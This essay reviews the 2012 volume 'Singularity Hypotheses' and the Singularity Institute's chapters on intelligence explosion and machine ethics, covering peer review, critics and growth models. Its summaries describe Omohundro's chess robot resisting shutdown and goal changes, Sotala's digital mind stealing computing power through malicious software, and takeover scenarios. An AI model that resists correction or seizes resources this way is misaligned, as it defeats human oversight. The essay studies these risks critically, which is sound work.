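The book's lead editor, Amnon Eden, was a computer scientist at the University of Essex. He had put out a call for papers, *Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies*, for a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich in October 2010. It already listed "safe and unsafe artificial general intelligence" among its topics. Shulman wrote a paper for that conference with Anders Sandberg of the FHI, so the people planning the book probably already knew of the institute. Eden's co-editors were three philosophers: James Moor of Dartmouth College, Johnny Søraker of the University of Twente and Eric Steinhart of William Paterson University. None of the four editors worked for the institute, so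 the book is a better test than the earlier volumes edited by the institute's allies.

Eden, Søraker and Moor promised an "edited, peer-reviewed volume" in their call for essays, *The Singularity Hypothesis*. Authors were to send an extended abstract by 15 January 2011 and a full essay of about 7,000 words by 30 September. The editors planned to notify them on "30 February 2012" (sic) and hoped to publish the book by the end of that year. Anyone could respond, and the editors asked readers to share the call, but they also approached people directly. On a later page, *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Moor and colleagues (2013) describe the contributors as invited and both the essays and the commentaries as peer reviewed.

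It is hard to judge how strict the review was. Muehlhauser ignored the comments he found unhelpful, and both of his chapters were still included. The deadlines and the length limit were flexible. In *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'*, he thanked someone called Kevin for suggesting "in February" that he submit an abstract. This was evidently February 2011, a month after the deadline and before he arrived as a visiting fellow. The call asked for about 15 pages, and each of his chapters fills about 26 in print, although a printed page may hold less than a manuscript page. "Peer reviewed" is also an odd description of chapter 15, which is the interim report of a panel that the main American AI association had set up to consider the long-term future of the field.

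Eden, Moor and colleagues edited *Singularity Hypotheses* without promoting the institute's view. In their introduction to the printed book, they asked "Existential risk or cultist fantasy?" and said that the idea of a singularity needed restating as a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture" before scientists could accept any version of it. They had put fifteen questions to the contributors, including what conditions were necessary and sufficient for an intelligence explosion and how likely one was. Other questions were whether anything could reliably be said to be accelerating, and whether Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, was on a par with the laws of thermodynamics.

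The nineteen chapters after the introduction fall into four parts. The first has four chapters arguing that a singularity through artificial superintelligence is probable. The second has five on the dangers, the third has four on superintelligence reached by enhancing or copying human minds, and the fourth has six by sceptics. Institute staff wrote three of the book's twenty chapters, and Joshua Fox, a research associate, wrote a fourth with Roman Yampolskiy, a former visiting fellow. These four chapters take up about a fifth of the pages. Goertzel, the institute's former director of research, co-wrote another chapter with Richard Loosemore.

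The institute's people wrote only a fifth of the book, but their chapters were concentrated in the institute's area of interest. They wrote three of the five chapters on the dangers of artificial superintelligence.

Most chapters in the book are followed directly by objections, in 21 short commentaries on 17 chapters. The economist Robin Hanson answered Muehlhauser and Salamon, Jordi Vallverdú answered Muehlhauser and Helm, and the philosopher Colin Allen answered Yudkowsky. Fox and Yampolskiy's chapter has no commentary. Nine of the commentaries are on the six chapters by sceptics. Two of those nine came from the institute's side, one by Yudkowsky and one by Michael Anissimov, who handled its media work. This arrangement is a point in the book's favour, because a named critic had the chance to point out, in the same volume, anything the referees had missed.

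The contents barely changed in the last stage of production. A provisional list on Steinhart's website, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, has the same 20 chapters and 21 commentaries as the printed book, in the same order. In print, Steve Omohundro's "Rationally-Shaped Artificial Intelligence" became "Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good", although the commentary on it still uses the old title. The printed book also adds Bart Selman as an author of the panel report, alongside Eric Horvitz. The institute's four chapters kept their titles and authors.

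### One chapter from abstract to hardback

"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" had different authors at first. The January 2011 abstract, titled *The Intelligence Explosion*, is by Salamon of the Singularity Institute and Bostrom of Oxford University. Its stated aim is to sketch what assumptions would make an intelligence explosion plausible, what evidence supports those assumptions, and why an intelligence explosion matters. Six short sections follow, from past changes in the speed of growth to the need for research.

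Muehlhauser later replaced Bostrom as co-author. Full essays were due at the end of September 2011, within weeks of the institute hiring Muehlhauser as a researcher, and he seems to have done much of the drafting from then on. When he first posted excerpts on LessWrong, Salamon's name came before his, but in print his comes first. The institute's main paper on the intelligence explosion had lost its Oxford co-author, and Bostrom has no other chapter in the book. Some of the abstract's wording survived. Its phrase about artificial systems whose capabilities "far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole" also appears in the opening lines of the printed chapter.

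Readers of the excerpts did a great deal of editing for free. One went through them almost sentence by sentence, and another later said that much of his feedback had gone into the next version. In February 2012 Muehlhauser posted the whole chapter, in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, while the book's referees were still considering it.

Many of the comments were the kind a good copy-editor would make. Muehlhauser warned that the bibliography was full of errors, and soon posted a corrected one. One reader asked what "better than chance" meant for a prediction that was a probability distribution. Another objected to a sentence implying that humanity had only one chance to build AI safely. He said that people had already failed to do it a million times, and that the authors presumably meant a single fatal failure would be enough. Muehlhauser accepted both points.

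Some of the advice was about reputation. One reader recommended a more recent review of research on brain size and intelligence, co-written by J. P. Rushton. Another replied that citing it was probably a bad idea because "Rushton is poison". The second reader said a Wikipedia editor had once tried to have him punished for citing it, and that he had avoided punishment by never mentioning race.

Perhaps the most useful critic was a newcomer who had never read an article about AI. This reader thought the three paragraphs on what the authors would not argue made them sound defensive from the start, and couldn't see how the chapter got from its first section to a "significant probability" of human-level AI this century. Someone else complained that the section on the basic drives of AI systems built a lot of speculation on little evidence. Rewording would not have answered either of the last two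 objections. LessWrong readers were good at finding loose wording, but unlike the book's intended readers, most of them already accepted the general picture.

On 31 March 2012 Muehlhauser replaced the drafts of both of his chapters with preprints. In June the editors posted a "(hopefully) final" table of contents on the book's blog, *Singularity Hypotheses*. That November, Muehlhauser's *Desired articles on AI risk?* still listed the book as forthcoming. According to the publisher's page for *Singularity Hypotheses*, the electronic edition came out on 3 April 2013 and the hardback ten days later, with a copyright date of 2012. The institute had changed its name by then. The printed chapter gives the authors' affiliation as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but the editors' introduction still places them at the Singularity Institute.

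The book took 27 months to go from the deadline for abstracts to hardback, and the preprint was free online for the last year. Muehlhauser's complaint about endless delays is a little unfair to this book, because the editors had always aimed for the end of 2012 and missed by just over three months. Three of Muehlhauser's eight forecasts depended on that date, with no room for a delay of even a few weeks.

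### Time and money

We have no good figure for the hours the staff spent on these papers, but they clearly had to fit them around other work. In February 2012, according to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, February 2012* (2012), Muehlhauser and Salamon released their draft and published a report on a workshop. Muehlhauser, who was also running the institute, worked on another article and wrote several posts for LessWrong. Salamon and Yudkowsky were setting up a separate organisation to teach rationality and testing lessons on small groups every week.

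On Helm's advice, the institute was moving most of its working hours to volunteers and hourly contractors, most of them remote. They included researchers, editors and people who typeset papers in LaTeX, the standard software for scientific documents. By March these remote collaborators were converting the institute's papers to a new template, summarising the literature on biases in human judgment, and finding old predictions about AI. The predictions presumably helped with Armstrong and Sotala's conference paper on that subject. Part of the work of making the papers look academic was clerical, so people other than the researchers could do it.

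The only known price for a paper is the $20,000 the institute gave the philosopher Rachael Briggs in February 2012 to write one on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of how an agent should choose when others can predict what it will do. *The Philosopher's Annual* had twice picked a paper of hers as one of the ten best of the year. The grant was more than half of what Salamon had been earning in a year. Briggs was an unusually accomplished outsider working on a technical subject, so the average paper surely cost less, but the grant suggests what the institute was willing to pay for work that professional philosophers would respect.

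Muehlhauser also spent time that February on another article, which did not produce the intended result. In its February report, the institute called it "forthcoming in *Communications of the ACM*", the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society for computer scientists. In the March report, it said that he had now submitted the article, which was about Friendly AI and had Bostrom as co-author. The institute had therefore called the article forthcoming before the magazine received it, which is a reason to be careful with its other uses of the word.

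*Communications of the ACM* would have brought the institute's case to more working computer scientists than any venue in the table. Muehlhauser's list for 2013 has a paper by the same two people on the same subject in *Think*, so the magazine presumably turned the article down, or the authors withdrew it. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2013), *Why We Need Friendly AI*, went online on 17 December 2013, 21 months after the submission to the magazine, and MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) announced it the next day. The paper is seven pages long, and *Think* is written for people with no training in philosophy.

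## How did it argue for an intelligence explosion?

The institute made its general case in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", the first chapter after the introduction to the Springer volume. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote it as a short review for newcomers, and for specialists who knew only one of the fields involved. They defended three claims:

- there is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100;
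- if they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion;
- an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

They also said they were not assuming that Moore's law would continue, that technological progress was exponential, that faster hardware would automatically mean faster thought, or that an intelligent machine would be conscious. They thought a more general program could pursue its goals without being conscious, as a chess program does when it wins games. They compared an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes, which happened many times by different routes, so an objection to one route would not be an objection to the outcome.

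For their definition of intelligence they started from a survey by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had found that most definitions come close to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Muehlhauser and Salamon called this ability optimization power. But two agents may be equally good at getting what they want while one of them needs far more time and computing to do it, and the other then seems more intelligent. So they followed Yudkowsky and divided by the cost:

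*intelligence = optimization power ÷ resources used*

Nobody has a unit for optimization power across all domains, so the formula is only a rough guide to comparing minds. It also fits awkwardly with the rest of the chapter. If a machine gets ten times as much hardware and becomes three times as capable, its intelligence has fallen by this definition, although it is now more dangerous. The argument about risk needs only optimization power. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) avoids the problem by asking how machines might come to have more optimization power than humans, and he counts allies and resources as part of that power.

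Muehlhauser and Salamon were strict about what counted as human-level AI. Watson, the IBM program that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, did not qualify because it could not do original science.

### Human-level AI before 2100

Muehlhauser and Salamon began their discussion of when human-level AI might arrive with a warning about all such forecasts. Most people are overconfident when they make forecasts, with weather forecasters among the few exceptions, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that experts' predictions were often little better than laypeople's. The two saw little reason to think AI forecasters had done better, but they noted that hardly any experts expected human-level AI within five years, while many expected it by 2050 or 2100.

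Sotala gives figures from two surveys on when advanced AI might arrive. At a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, the median estimates for a machine that could pass third grade were a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2030 and 90% by 2075. At the Winter Intelligence Conference in 2011, the corresponding dates for human-level AI were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Both sets of figures are the opinions of people who chose to attend conferences on the subject.

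Muehlhauser and Salamon also considered how long researchers had been trying to build human-level AI without success, starting from the 1956 summer conference at Dartmouth College that launched the field. Their toy model assumes that a coin toss each year decides whether AI arrives, and that nobody knows how the coin is weighted. If the chance of AI were 10% a year, the probability of 56 years without it would be 0.9⁵⁶, or about 0.3%. If the chance were 1% a year, the probability would be about 57%, and if it were one in a million, a wait that long would be almost certain. The long wait is therefore strong evidence against a high chance of AI next year, but very weak evidence about whether the remaining wait is a century or a million years.

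Another of their arguments used whole brain emulation, which means copying the structure of a brain into software in enough detail for the copy to think. Nobody would have to understand intelligence to do this, so they considered it largely an engineering problem, with a more predictable date than other kinds of AI. Even so, a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom, which Sotala cites, put the computing power required anywhere from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second, a ten-million-fold range. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a million dollars to buy that much sometime between 2019 and 2044. In a later chapter of Eden and colleagues' book, the biologist Dennis Bray objected that a real brain acquires its abilities over a long period of development, and that no simulation came close to its complexity. AI has since advanced much faster than emulation.

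The authors then listed what might slow progress, such as the end of Moore's law, a shortage of easy discoveries or the collapse of society. They weighed these against larger datasets, better algorithms, more hardware and the money that companies and governments would have reason to spend. Some of this rests on good evidence. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, ran about 1.5 trillion instructions per second. Six years later, a program called Deep Junior played at a similar level with a hundredth of that.

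They concluded that it would be a mistake to be 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive this century, given the field's record of failed predictions, and also a mistake to be 90% confident that it wouldn't, which leaves any probability from 10% to 90%. They admitted that this claim was not scientific, because technological forecasting was not advanced enough, but they thought it reasonable. The "significant probability" came from their own judgement, and one LessWrong reader of the draft hadn't been able to see where it came from. Still, their argument doesn't need much more than this, since even a 10% chance of something so important would justify some research.

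### What a machine could do that a brain can't

Human-level AI would not by itself be an intelligence explosion. To argue that one could follow, Muehlhauser and Salamon listed seven advantages that a machine could have over a brain. Sotala discussed machine advantages in more detail, grouping them under hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and the handicaps of human thinking. The table compares the advantages with human limits and shows what kind of support each advantage has.

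| Advantage | The human limit | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| More computing resources | A brain has 85 to 100 billion neurons, limited by its volume and energy supply | Measurement for the brain; the benefit of extra hardware is a guess |
| Faster signals | Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less | Measurement |
| Longer sequences of steps | A brain can't quickly do a task that needs more than about 100 steps in a row | Estimate from the slowness of neurons |
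| Copying | A child needs two or three decades to become productive | Ordinary experience with software |
| Editing | Nobody can perform precise, repeatable surgery on a person's mind | Argument, which assumes that someone understands the machine's design |
| Shared goals | People in large groups tend to leave the work to others | Economic theory about people; argument about copies |
| Better reasoning | People make systematic errors of judgement | Experiments on people; argument about machines |

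The measurements show that brains have limits which computers don't share, but not how much more intelligent a machine would become by escaping them. As evidence that extra hardware would help, Muehlhauser and Salamon pointed out that human brains are about 3.5 times the size of chimpanzee brains, and that brain size correlates with IQ in humans at about 0.35. That correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variation in IQ. The comparison with chimpanzees is stronger evidence, but human brains differ from theirs in more than size.

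Sotala noted that a mind running 10% faster than its rivals would gain more than an extra month of thinking every year. But computers were already gaining power mainly by doing more things at once, and some tasks can't be split up. He cited Amdahl's law, under which a task runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast if a fraction *f* of it can be divided among *n* processors. If 95% of the work can be divided, a thousand processors give a speed-up of about 20, and no number can give more than 20. Sotala thought the extra processors might still help by letting a mind consider more possibilities at once, which would be more like having a better working memory than thinking faster.

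Better software could matter more. He cites a report by the US president's science advisers on a production-planning problem that a computer would have needed 82 years to solve in 1988 and could solve in about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of roughly 43,000. This is good evidence that algorithms can improve enormously, but it is one benchmark in one branch of mathematics, and people made the improvements.

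Sotala imagined a digital mind that stole computing power with malicious software and estimated that it could run 12,000 copies of itself. He assumed that it could take over around 350,000 computers, about as many as the largest known networks of infected machines, that personal computers had become a hundred times more powerful, and that one mind needed 10¹³ operations per second. He called the estimate relatively conservative, but it depends almost entirely on the last assumption. By his own figures, emulating a brain in real time would take at least 10¹⁸ operations per second, and the whole stolen network would provide only about 10¹⁷, too few for a single copy.

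Copies of the same mind could also co-operate unusually well. The economist Mancur Olson had argued that large groups of self-interested people struggle to get even things they all want, because each person can benefit without contributing. Copies with the same goals and no attachment to their individual survival would not have this problem. A digital mind might also edit out boredom, or share a skill with its copies as soon as one of them learned it.

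Nearly all of these advantages depend on two conditions Sotala identified: hardware has to keep improving, and minds have to be easy to modify. If general intelligence turned out to be a large collection of special tricks with no simple theory behind it, even a very capable machine might be slow and difficult to improve. He also thought that the possibility of a takeover within hours or weeks had perhaps received too much attention. Digital minds that took years or decades to pull ahead could be dangerous too, especially if a breakthrough in hardware came after people had got used to them. An essay published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, named the general claim the "Decisive Advantage Thesis" and pointed to Sotala's paper for evidence. That is fair, but the paper lists possible advantages and doesn't estimate their combined effect.

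### From self-improvement to an explosion

Muehlhauser and Salamon also gave a reason to expect that a machine with all these advantages would use them. Drawing on Steve Omohundro and Bostrom, they argued that machines with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because those are useful for almost any final goal.

Omohundro illustrates the idea in his own chapter with a robot built to play chess. The robot would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off. It would also have a reason to resist changes to its goals, since a later version with different goals would play less chess. More computers and greater intelligence would help it play better. These subgoals follow from the robot's goal of winning at chess and its ability to work out what would help, so nobody has to program them in.

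In 2012, no experiments supported this argument. It assumes a machine that plans ahead, understands its own situation and chooses actions by their expected results. Deep Blue didn't try to stop anyone from switching it off, but it had no way of representing the switch. The argument doesn't establish how closely a real AI would fit the assumption.

A machine's wish to become more intelligent would set off the feedback that Good had described. The machine could edit its own code, build a separate successor, or work with many other machines on the next generation, so Muehlhauser and Salamon considered the "self" in "self-improvement" a little misleading. For more detail, they referred readers to Chalmers, who had set out the argument in numbered premises. They declined to discuss how quickly the explosion would happen or whether one machine would end up in control.

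But feedback doesn't guarantee an explosion. Suppose that the rate at which intelligence grows depends on how much of it the machines already have, so that

*dI/dt = c·Iᵏ*

where *I* is the level of intelligence, *c* is a constant, and *k* describes how strongly present ability helps further research. If *k* is 1, intelligence grows exponentially. If *k* is greater than 1, growth accelerates so much that the formula reaches infinity at a definite date, which in practice means that growth continues until something else stops it. If *k* is less than 1, the machines keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. In all three cases machines are improving machines.

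The chapter doesn't estimate anything like *k*, so its evidence doesn't settle which case is likely. It is probably right that humans aren't close to the highest possible intelligence, but that is not a reason to expect rapid improvement. In a related objection to Chalmers, the computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that an endless series of improvements can add up to a limited total. Yudkowsky explored the institute's question of returns further in a separate 2013 report. The chapter's most important claim, that there is "a good chance" of an intelligence explosion, has the least evidence behind it.

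### What would follow, and what to do

If machines became far more capable than people, Muehlhauser and Salamon thought, people would be in roughly the position of apes when humans took over the planet. The machines would be better at manufacturing, science and strategy, and people would have little to bargain with. Like Vassar in his letter, they expected either ruin or great benefit, depending on the goals the builders had managed to give the machines.

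The main recommendation was "differential intellectual progress", which means giving priority to research that reduces risk. Work on AI safety should advance faster than work on making AI more capable, so that the first superhuman machine is safe. This is sensible advice if the rest of the argument is correct, but it leaves open who would follow it. James Miller, an economist with a chapter in Eden and colleagues' book, argued that a company able to build such a machine could earn trillions for its investors and might deliberately make its software incompatible with a Friendly AI framework.

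Another economist, Robin Hanson, wrote the printed commentary on Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter. A later LessWrong post, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, reproduces it in full. Hanson thought their worries had little to do with AI. In his account, human power has grown faster and faster throughout history, and people's values have changed along with it. Each lifetime therefore contains more change than the last, and older people increasingly have to live alongside younger, more powerful generations whose values they dislike. On this view, intelligent machines are simply our next descendants, and it doesn't matter much whether they are made of metal or flesh.

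Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. Hanson complained that Muehlhauser and Salamon found modest success unacceptable and wanted complete control before they would let anyone proceed. He called people with this view "value totalitarians". He also doubted that their plan would work, because it required an early and efficient form of AI whose design people could understand, and either every team in the world to adopt good values or the first successful team to stop all the others. He was wary of the power this would require, though he granted that the plan deserved to be among the options.

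The LessWrong poster suggested a reply for Muehlhauser and Salamon, who might have answered differently. The poster argued that nobody would treat a computer virus or a nuclear weapon like a child just because it can be called our "descendant", so Hanson would have to show that AI resembles children in the ways that matter. The poster also argued that an AI's builders can't avoid choosing its goals, so if giving it friendly goals is brainwashing, giving it unfriendly ones is too. A commenter added that human generations have rarely disagreed about whether to dismantle the Earth for computing material, though they have disagreed about gods and enemies.

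The reply is right about the analogy, because children inherit most of their nature from their parents and the chapter was about machines that might share none of it. But the reply doesn't address Hanson's worry about power. A team that could impose its chosen values on the first superintelligence and prevent anyone else from building another would have more control over the future than any government has ever had. This is no less alarming just because somebody has to choose the values.

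Hanson also didn't test the claim about an explosion in his commentary, because he set aside most of the chapter's discussion of the timing and likelihood of AI as irrelevant. He objected to that claim elsewhere. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, called him one of the most informed critics of a "local" explosion, in which one small team discovers a big improvement in its AI's design and quickly pulls ahead of everyone else. That objection would have been more useful to print next to the chapter.

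### The view from the AI association

The book's most authoritative doubts came from a panel of leading AI researchers. The president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence set up the panel in 2008, and it met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. Horvitz and Selman, who chaired it, reported that members were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control over intelligent machines. The members wanted researchers to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and to draw attention to nearer problems, including privacy, criminal uses of AI, and legal responsibility for what automated systems do.

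The interim report gives hardly any reasons for this scepticism. Horvitz and Selman mention the researchers' "overall comfort" and recommend sharing the rationale for it, but they don't share it themselves. Their closest thing to an argument is a remark that AI scientists found the field's progress somewhat disappointing. The report is useful evidence of what prominent researchers believed, and the institute could not dismiss it. However, Muehlhauser and Salamon had just given reasons to distrust expert forecasts about AI, and those reasons apply to the panel's forecast as much as to more enthusiastic ones. Some panel members also thought that researchers should define "intelligence explosion" better and study how likely its different forms were, which is close to what the institute wanted.

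Two commentaries follow the report. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, thought the panel's view reflected disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, and he argued that one might still come fairly soon. He mentioned deep learning, which uses many layers of artificial neurons, as a promising result of recent neuroscience. He warned that simply dismissing human-level AI might be a historic mistake. He was right to take deep learning seriously, but he did not say why human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge mostly listed points in the report that he agreed with and did not address the panel's doubts.

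### Growth curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had the most confident title in the book, "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen". His target was Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* relies on exponential trends in technology. Modis replied that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly at first, but they run short of grass and the population levels off. The usual formula for this kind of growth is the logistic curve,

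*X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))*

where *M* is the final ceiling, *t₀* the midpoint and *a* the steepness. Its early part is almost indistinguishable from an exponential.

Modis used this to estimate how much growth remains. When an S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is about 15% above it, and he thought most people would notice the difference by then. So a trend that has just begun to fall noticeably behind its exponential has about seven times its present level still to come. He also argued that a process can't have much impact on society before it reaches around 10% of its ceiling. After looking at American oil production, transistors on microchips and world population, he concluded that a trend would grow by a factor of at most about 14 after its exponential growth starts to look dramatic. He thought that was too little for a singularity by mid-century.

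The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the ceiling only for a trend that has already begun to depart from exponential growth. If a trend still looks exponential, its ceiling could be ten times the present level or a billion times. The 10% rule was meant to exclude the higher ceilings, but he supported it mainly with an analogy to tree seedlings, which rabbits can eat while they are small. His own ceiling for population depended heavily on the period he chose. An S-curve fitted to the twentieth century levelled off within this century, while one fitted to the last two thousand years reached a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in about 2700.

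Some of his forecasts were too low. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% to a temporary ceiling of 33%, but well over half of the people there are now online. He also thought the number of transistors on a chip would grow no more than eightfold from its level in about 2012. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had about 7 billion transistors in 2012, and its H100 had 80 billion in 2022, more than eleven times as many. Graphics chips differ from the Intel processors he plotted, so the comparison isn't exact, but his limit was clearly too low for graphics chips.

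Modis also tried to measure change over the whole history of the universe. From fifteen lists of important events, he drew 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumed that all were equally important and that the change each one brought was inversely proportional to the time before the next. An exponential curve fitted to this data predicted the next milestones in 2009 and 2015, then infinite change in about 2022. A logistic curve predicted them in 2033 and 2078. No obvious candidate had appeared by 2012, which Modis counted in favour of the logistic curve. But one of the lists consisted of his own guesses, and in an afterthought he wondered whether milestones cluster near the present only because people remember recent events better. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an enthusiast for the singularity, raised the same doubt about a similar pattern in his chapter of the book.

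In his commentary, Kurzweil complained that Modis had attacked a position he didn't hold. Kurzweil had written in several places that each technology follows an S-curve. He claimed that a new technology takes over when the old one runs out of room to improve, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes, so the amount of computing a dollar buys keeps growing exponentially. He dismissed as irrelevant the car accidents and AIDS cases that Modis had used to show that society controls runaway trends. He agreed that there was an ultimate limit but calculated from physics that it was trillions of times above the present level.

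Kurzweil was right about the car accidents. But Modis had discussed the succession of technologies, and argued that the small S-curves add up to a large one with its own ceiling. Kurzweil called this irrelevant, although his trillion-fold limit was in effect his answer to it. The limit is a reasonable answer to the claim that growth must stop soon, but it doesn't show that engineers will get anywhere near it. Neither man had much evidence about how more computing would affect intelligence.

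Vinge's commentary is much shorter and more useful. He defined the singularity as the rise of superhuman intelligence through technology. Under that definition, the questions are how much computing and what kind of software this would take, and whether progress will reach that level before it slows down. Progress that eventually levels off could still get there. This is also why Modis's chapter does so little to weaken Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument, since they had cited it and said that they weren't assuming exponential progress.

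One of Modis's arguments concerned the institute more directly. He wrote that people who gave superhuman machines all their knowledge would surely withhold the power to overtake humanity, or build in a mechanism to prevent it. The institute existed because its staff thought nobody knew how to build such a mechanism. Modis assumed that somebody would, and neither commentary mentions this argument.

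### Would success slow research down?

Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, cognitive scientists at the University of Messina, were more sympathetic to AI and found none of the philosophical objections to intelligent machines compelling. But they doubted that progress would speed up as machines approached human abilities. They wrote that, in their experience, each success reveals how complicated intelligence is. Researchers who learn to simulate one mental process find that it depends on others, and each of these becomes a new field with its own problems.

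They put this into a simple formula. Let *b* be a machine's performance on one mental process, from 0 for hopeless to 1 for fully intelligent. The distance between the machine and full intelligence is then the sum of the shortfalls over all the processes that researchers know about:

*D = Σ(1 − b)*

Research steadily pushes each *b* towards 1. But every few years some processes give rise to new ones, which begin near 0. When Plebe and Perconti ran the model with new processes appearing every five or eight years, *D* increased over a century. In a milder version, later processes mattered less and appeared less often, and *D* hovered around its starting value.

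The result in the first version follows directly from the assumptions. If the list of processes grows by a fixed percentage forever, the newest and least developed ones always make up the same share of a growing list, so the total shortfall has to rise however fast researchers improve each process. The authors acknowledged that it might seem paradoxical for machines to be further from intelligence after a hundred years of improvement. They explained that *D* measures only the distance to what researchers currently think intelligence involves.

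That explanation is a major concession. Plebe and Perconti also wrote down a version of *D* that counts every process intelligence requires, including undiscovered ones. Each undiscovered process already adds a full 1 to the total, so discovering it adds nothing, and research can only lower *D*. They set this version aside because nobody knows the full list in advance, but it better measures how capable machines are becoming. The slowdown in their model is a change in researchers' understanding of the task, which may be real and discouraging but doesn't make the machines any less able.

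Plebe and Perconti's examples were better evidence than the formula. They chose artificial vision as a leading example because of its long history. In autumn 2012, a few months before the book came out, a neural network won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against about 26% for the runner-up. Similar networks soon replaced much of the specialised work in the field. Plebe and Perconti had acknowledged that a new method sometimes helps with many problems at once, citing an earlier generation of neural networks, but they expected such interactions to worsen the slowdown overall.

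The model also describes research by people, while the institute's argument was about what happens when machines take it over. Plebe and Perconti treated machines that design machines separately. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter had already given the institute's reason for expecting a difference, and Sotala uses it for the same purpose. Human technology and organisation have improved for thousands of years, and each improvement has helped with the next, but the brain doing the work has stayed much the same. A machine could also improve the mind doing the work. It would still have to cope with newly discovered problems, so Plebe and Perconti could be right that fields multiply and the institute could be right that researchers would get faster. Which effect is larger again depends on returns, which neither side had measured.

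### Is it a matter of faith?

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello objected to the way people come to believe in a singularity. Their chapter in Eden and colleagues' book placed the singularity among events that are weighty, unseen and distant in time, with the miracles of Christianity as the main examples. They considered two respectable ways to support such a belief, reasoning from principles and evidence from experience, and concluded that neither supported belief in the singularity. They therefore called the believers fideists, people who rely on faith where they ought to have reasons. They added that the singularity might still happen.

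This criticism is fair when aimed at someone who is certain that an intelligence explosion is coming, but less fair to Muehlhauser and Salamon, who gave a range of probabilities and considerations on both sides. They had conceded that their forecast of human-level AI was not scientific, but people constantly have to make decisions about wars, epidemics and new technologies on evidence of the same quality, and doing so isn't usually a sign of faith. The criticism is strongest against the step from human-level AI to an explosion. They had a plausible mechanism and some measured limits of the human brain, but they trusted the mechanism to be strong enough without any evidence that it was.

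By 2026, AI companies were using their own systems for a growing part of AI research, so the feedback that Muehlhauser and Salamon described exists at least in a weak form. People still set the priorities and have to correct much of the work. An intelligence explosion is much harder to dismiss than it was when the book came out, but researchers still dispute whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find, the step in the argument that lacked evidence at the time.

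## How did it present the problem of machine values?

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) argued that it is a mistake to expect a very intelligent machine to be wise and kind, and that nobody yet knew what goals to give such a machine. Someone could accept the case for an intelligence explosion and still make this mistake. Springer printed the chapter under its draft title, "The Singularity and Machine Ethics". The title above is from the institute's own edition, which has minor changes.

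Muehlhauser and Helm thought the word "intelligence" was partly to blame, because people associate it with good qualities such as carefulness and honesty. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had suggested that machines may turn out more moral than we are, partly because human criminality falls as IQ rises. Muehlhauser and Helm answered that this pattern may come from human brains and societies, which makes it a poor guide to machines. They replaced "superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer", meaning a machine that is extremely good at achieving its goals, whatever they are. If its goal is to make paperclips, it won't develop modesty and decide that there are enough.

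### The genie

Muehlhauser and Helm posed a thought experiment in which an unstoppable genie gives you fifty years to write down a consistent set of moral principles covering every situation. When it returns, it will enforce them throughout the universe, forever and without exceptions. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. They called it the Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that in some stories follows its orders exactly, with unfortunate results.

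Philosophers have found counterexamples to every moral theory. For example, a theory might forbid you to stop and save a car crash victim because you had promised to meet someone for lunch. Such a flaw is embarrassing in a philosophical debate, but it would be catastrophic if a superintelligent machine enforced the theory everywhere.

Muehlhauser and Helm attributed the genie's danger to two properties, superpower and literalness. Superpower lets it reach its goals by methods people would never have thought of. Literalness makes it act on the exact specification and ignore whatever common sense would have added. They expected a superoptimizer to have both, since common sense is a set of human adaptations that an artificial mind need not share.

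Yudkowsky's chapter in Eden and colleagues' book has the better answer to the obvious objection that a very intelligent machine would know what we meant. He argued that the machine doesn't receive its code as an instruction it can question, because "the code is the AI". It could understand that its builders had meant something else and still have no reason to care. Language models have since become good at working out what people mean, so his distinction between knowing what people want and wanting it has held up much better than the idea that machines would lack common sense.

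### Maximising pleasure

Hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, is the easiest goal to follow all the way through. The builders can't simply type in the word "pleasure", because they have to tell the machine what to measure. Muehlhauser and Helm turned to the neuroscience of the time, which held that pleasure is not itself a sensation. Small regions of the brain called hedonic hotspots add a "pleasure gloss" to sensations that are not pleasant in themselves. So let *g* be the strength of that gloss in one person's brain at one moment, and tell the machine to maximise

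*S = the sum of g over all people and all moments*

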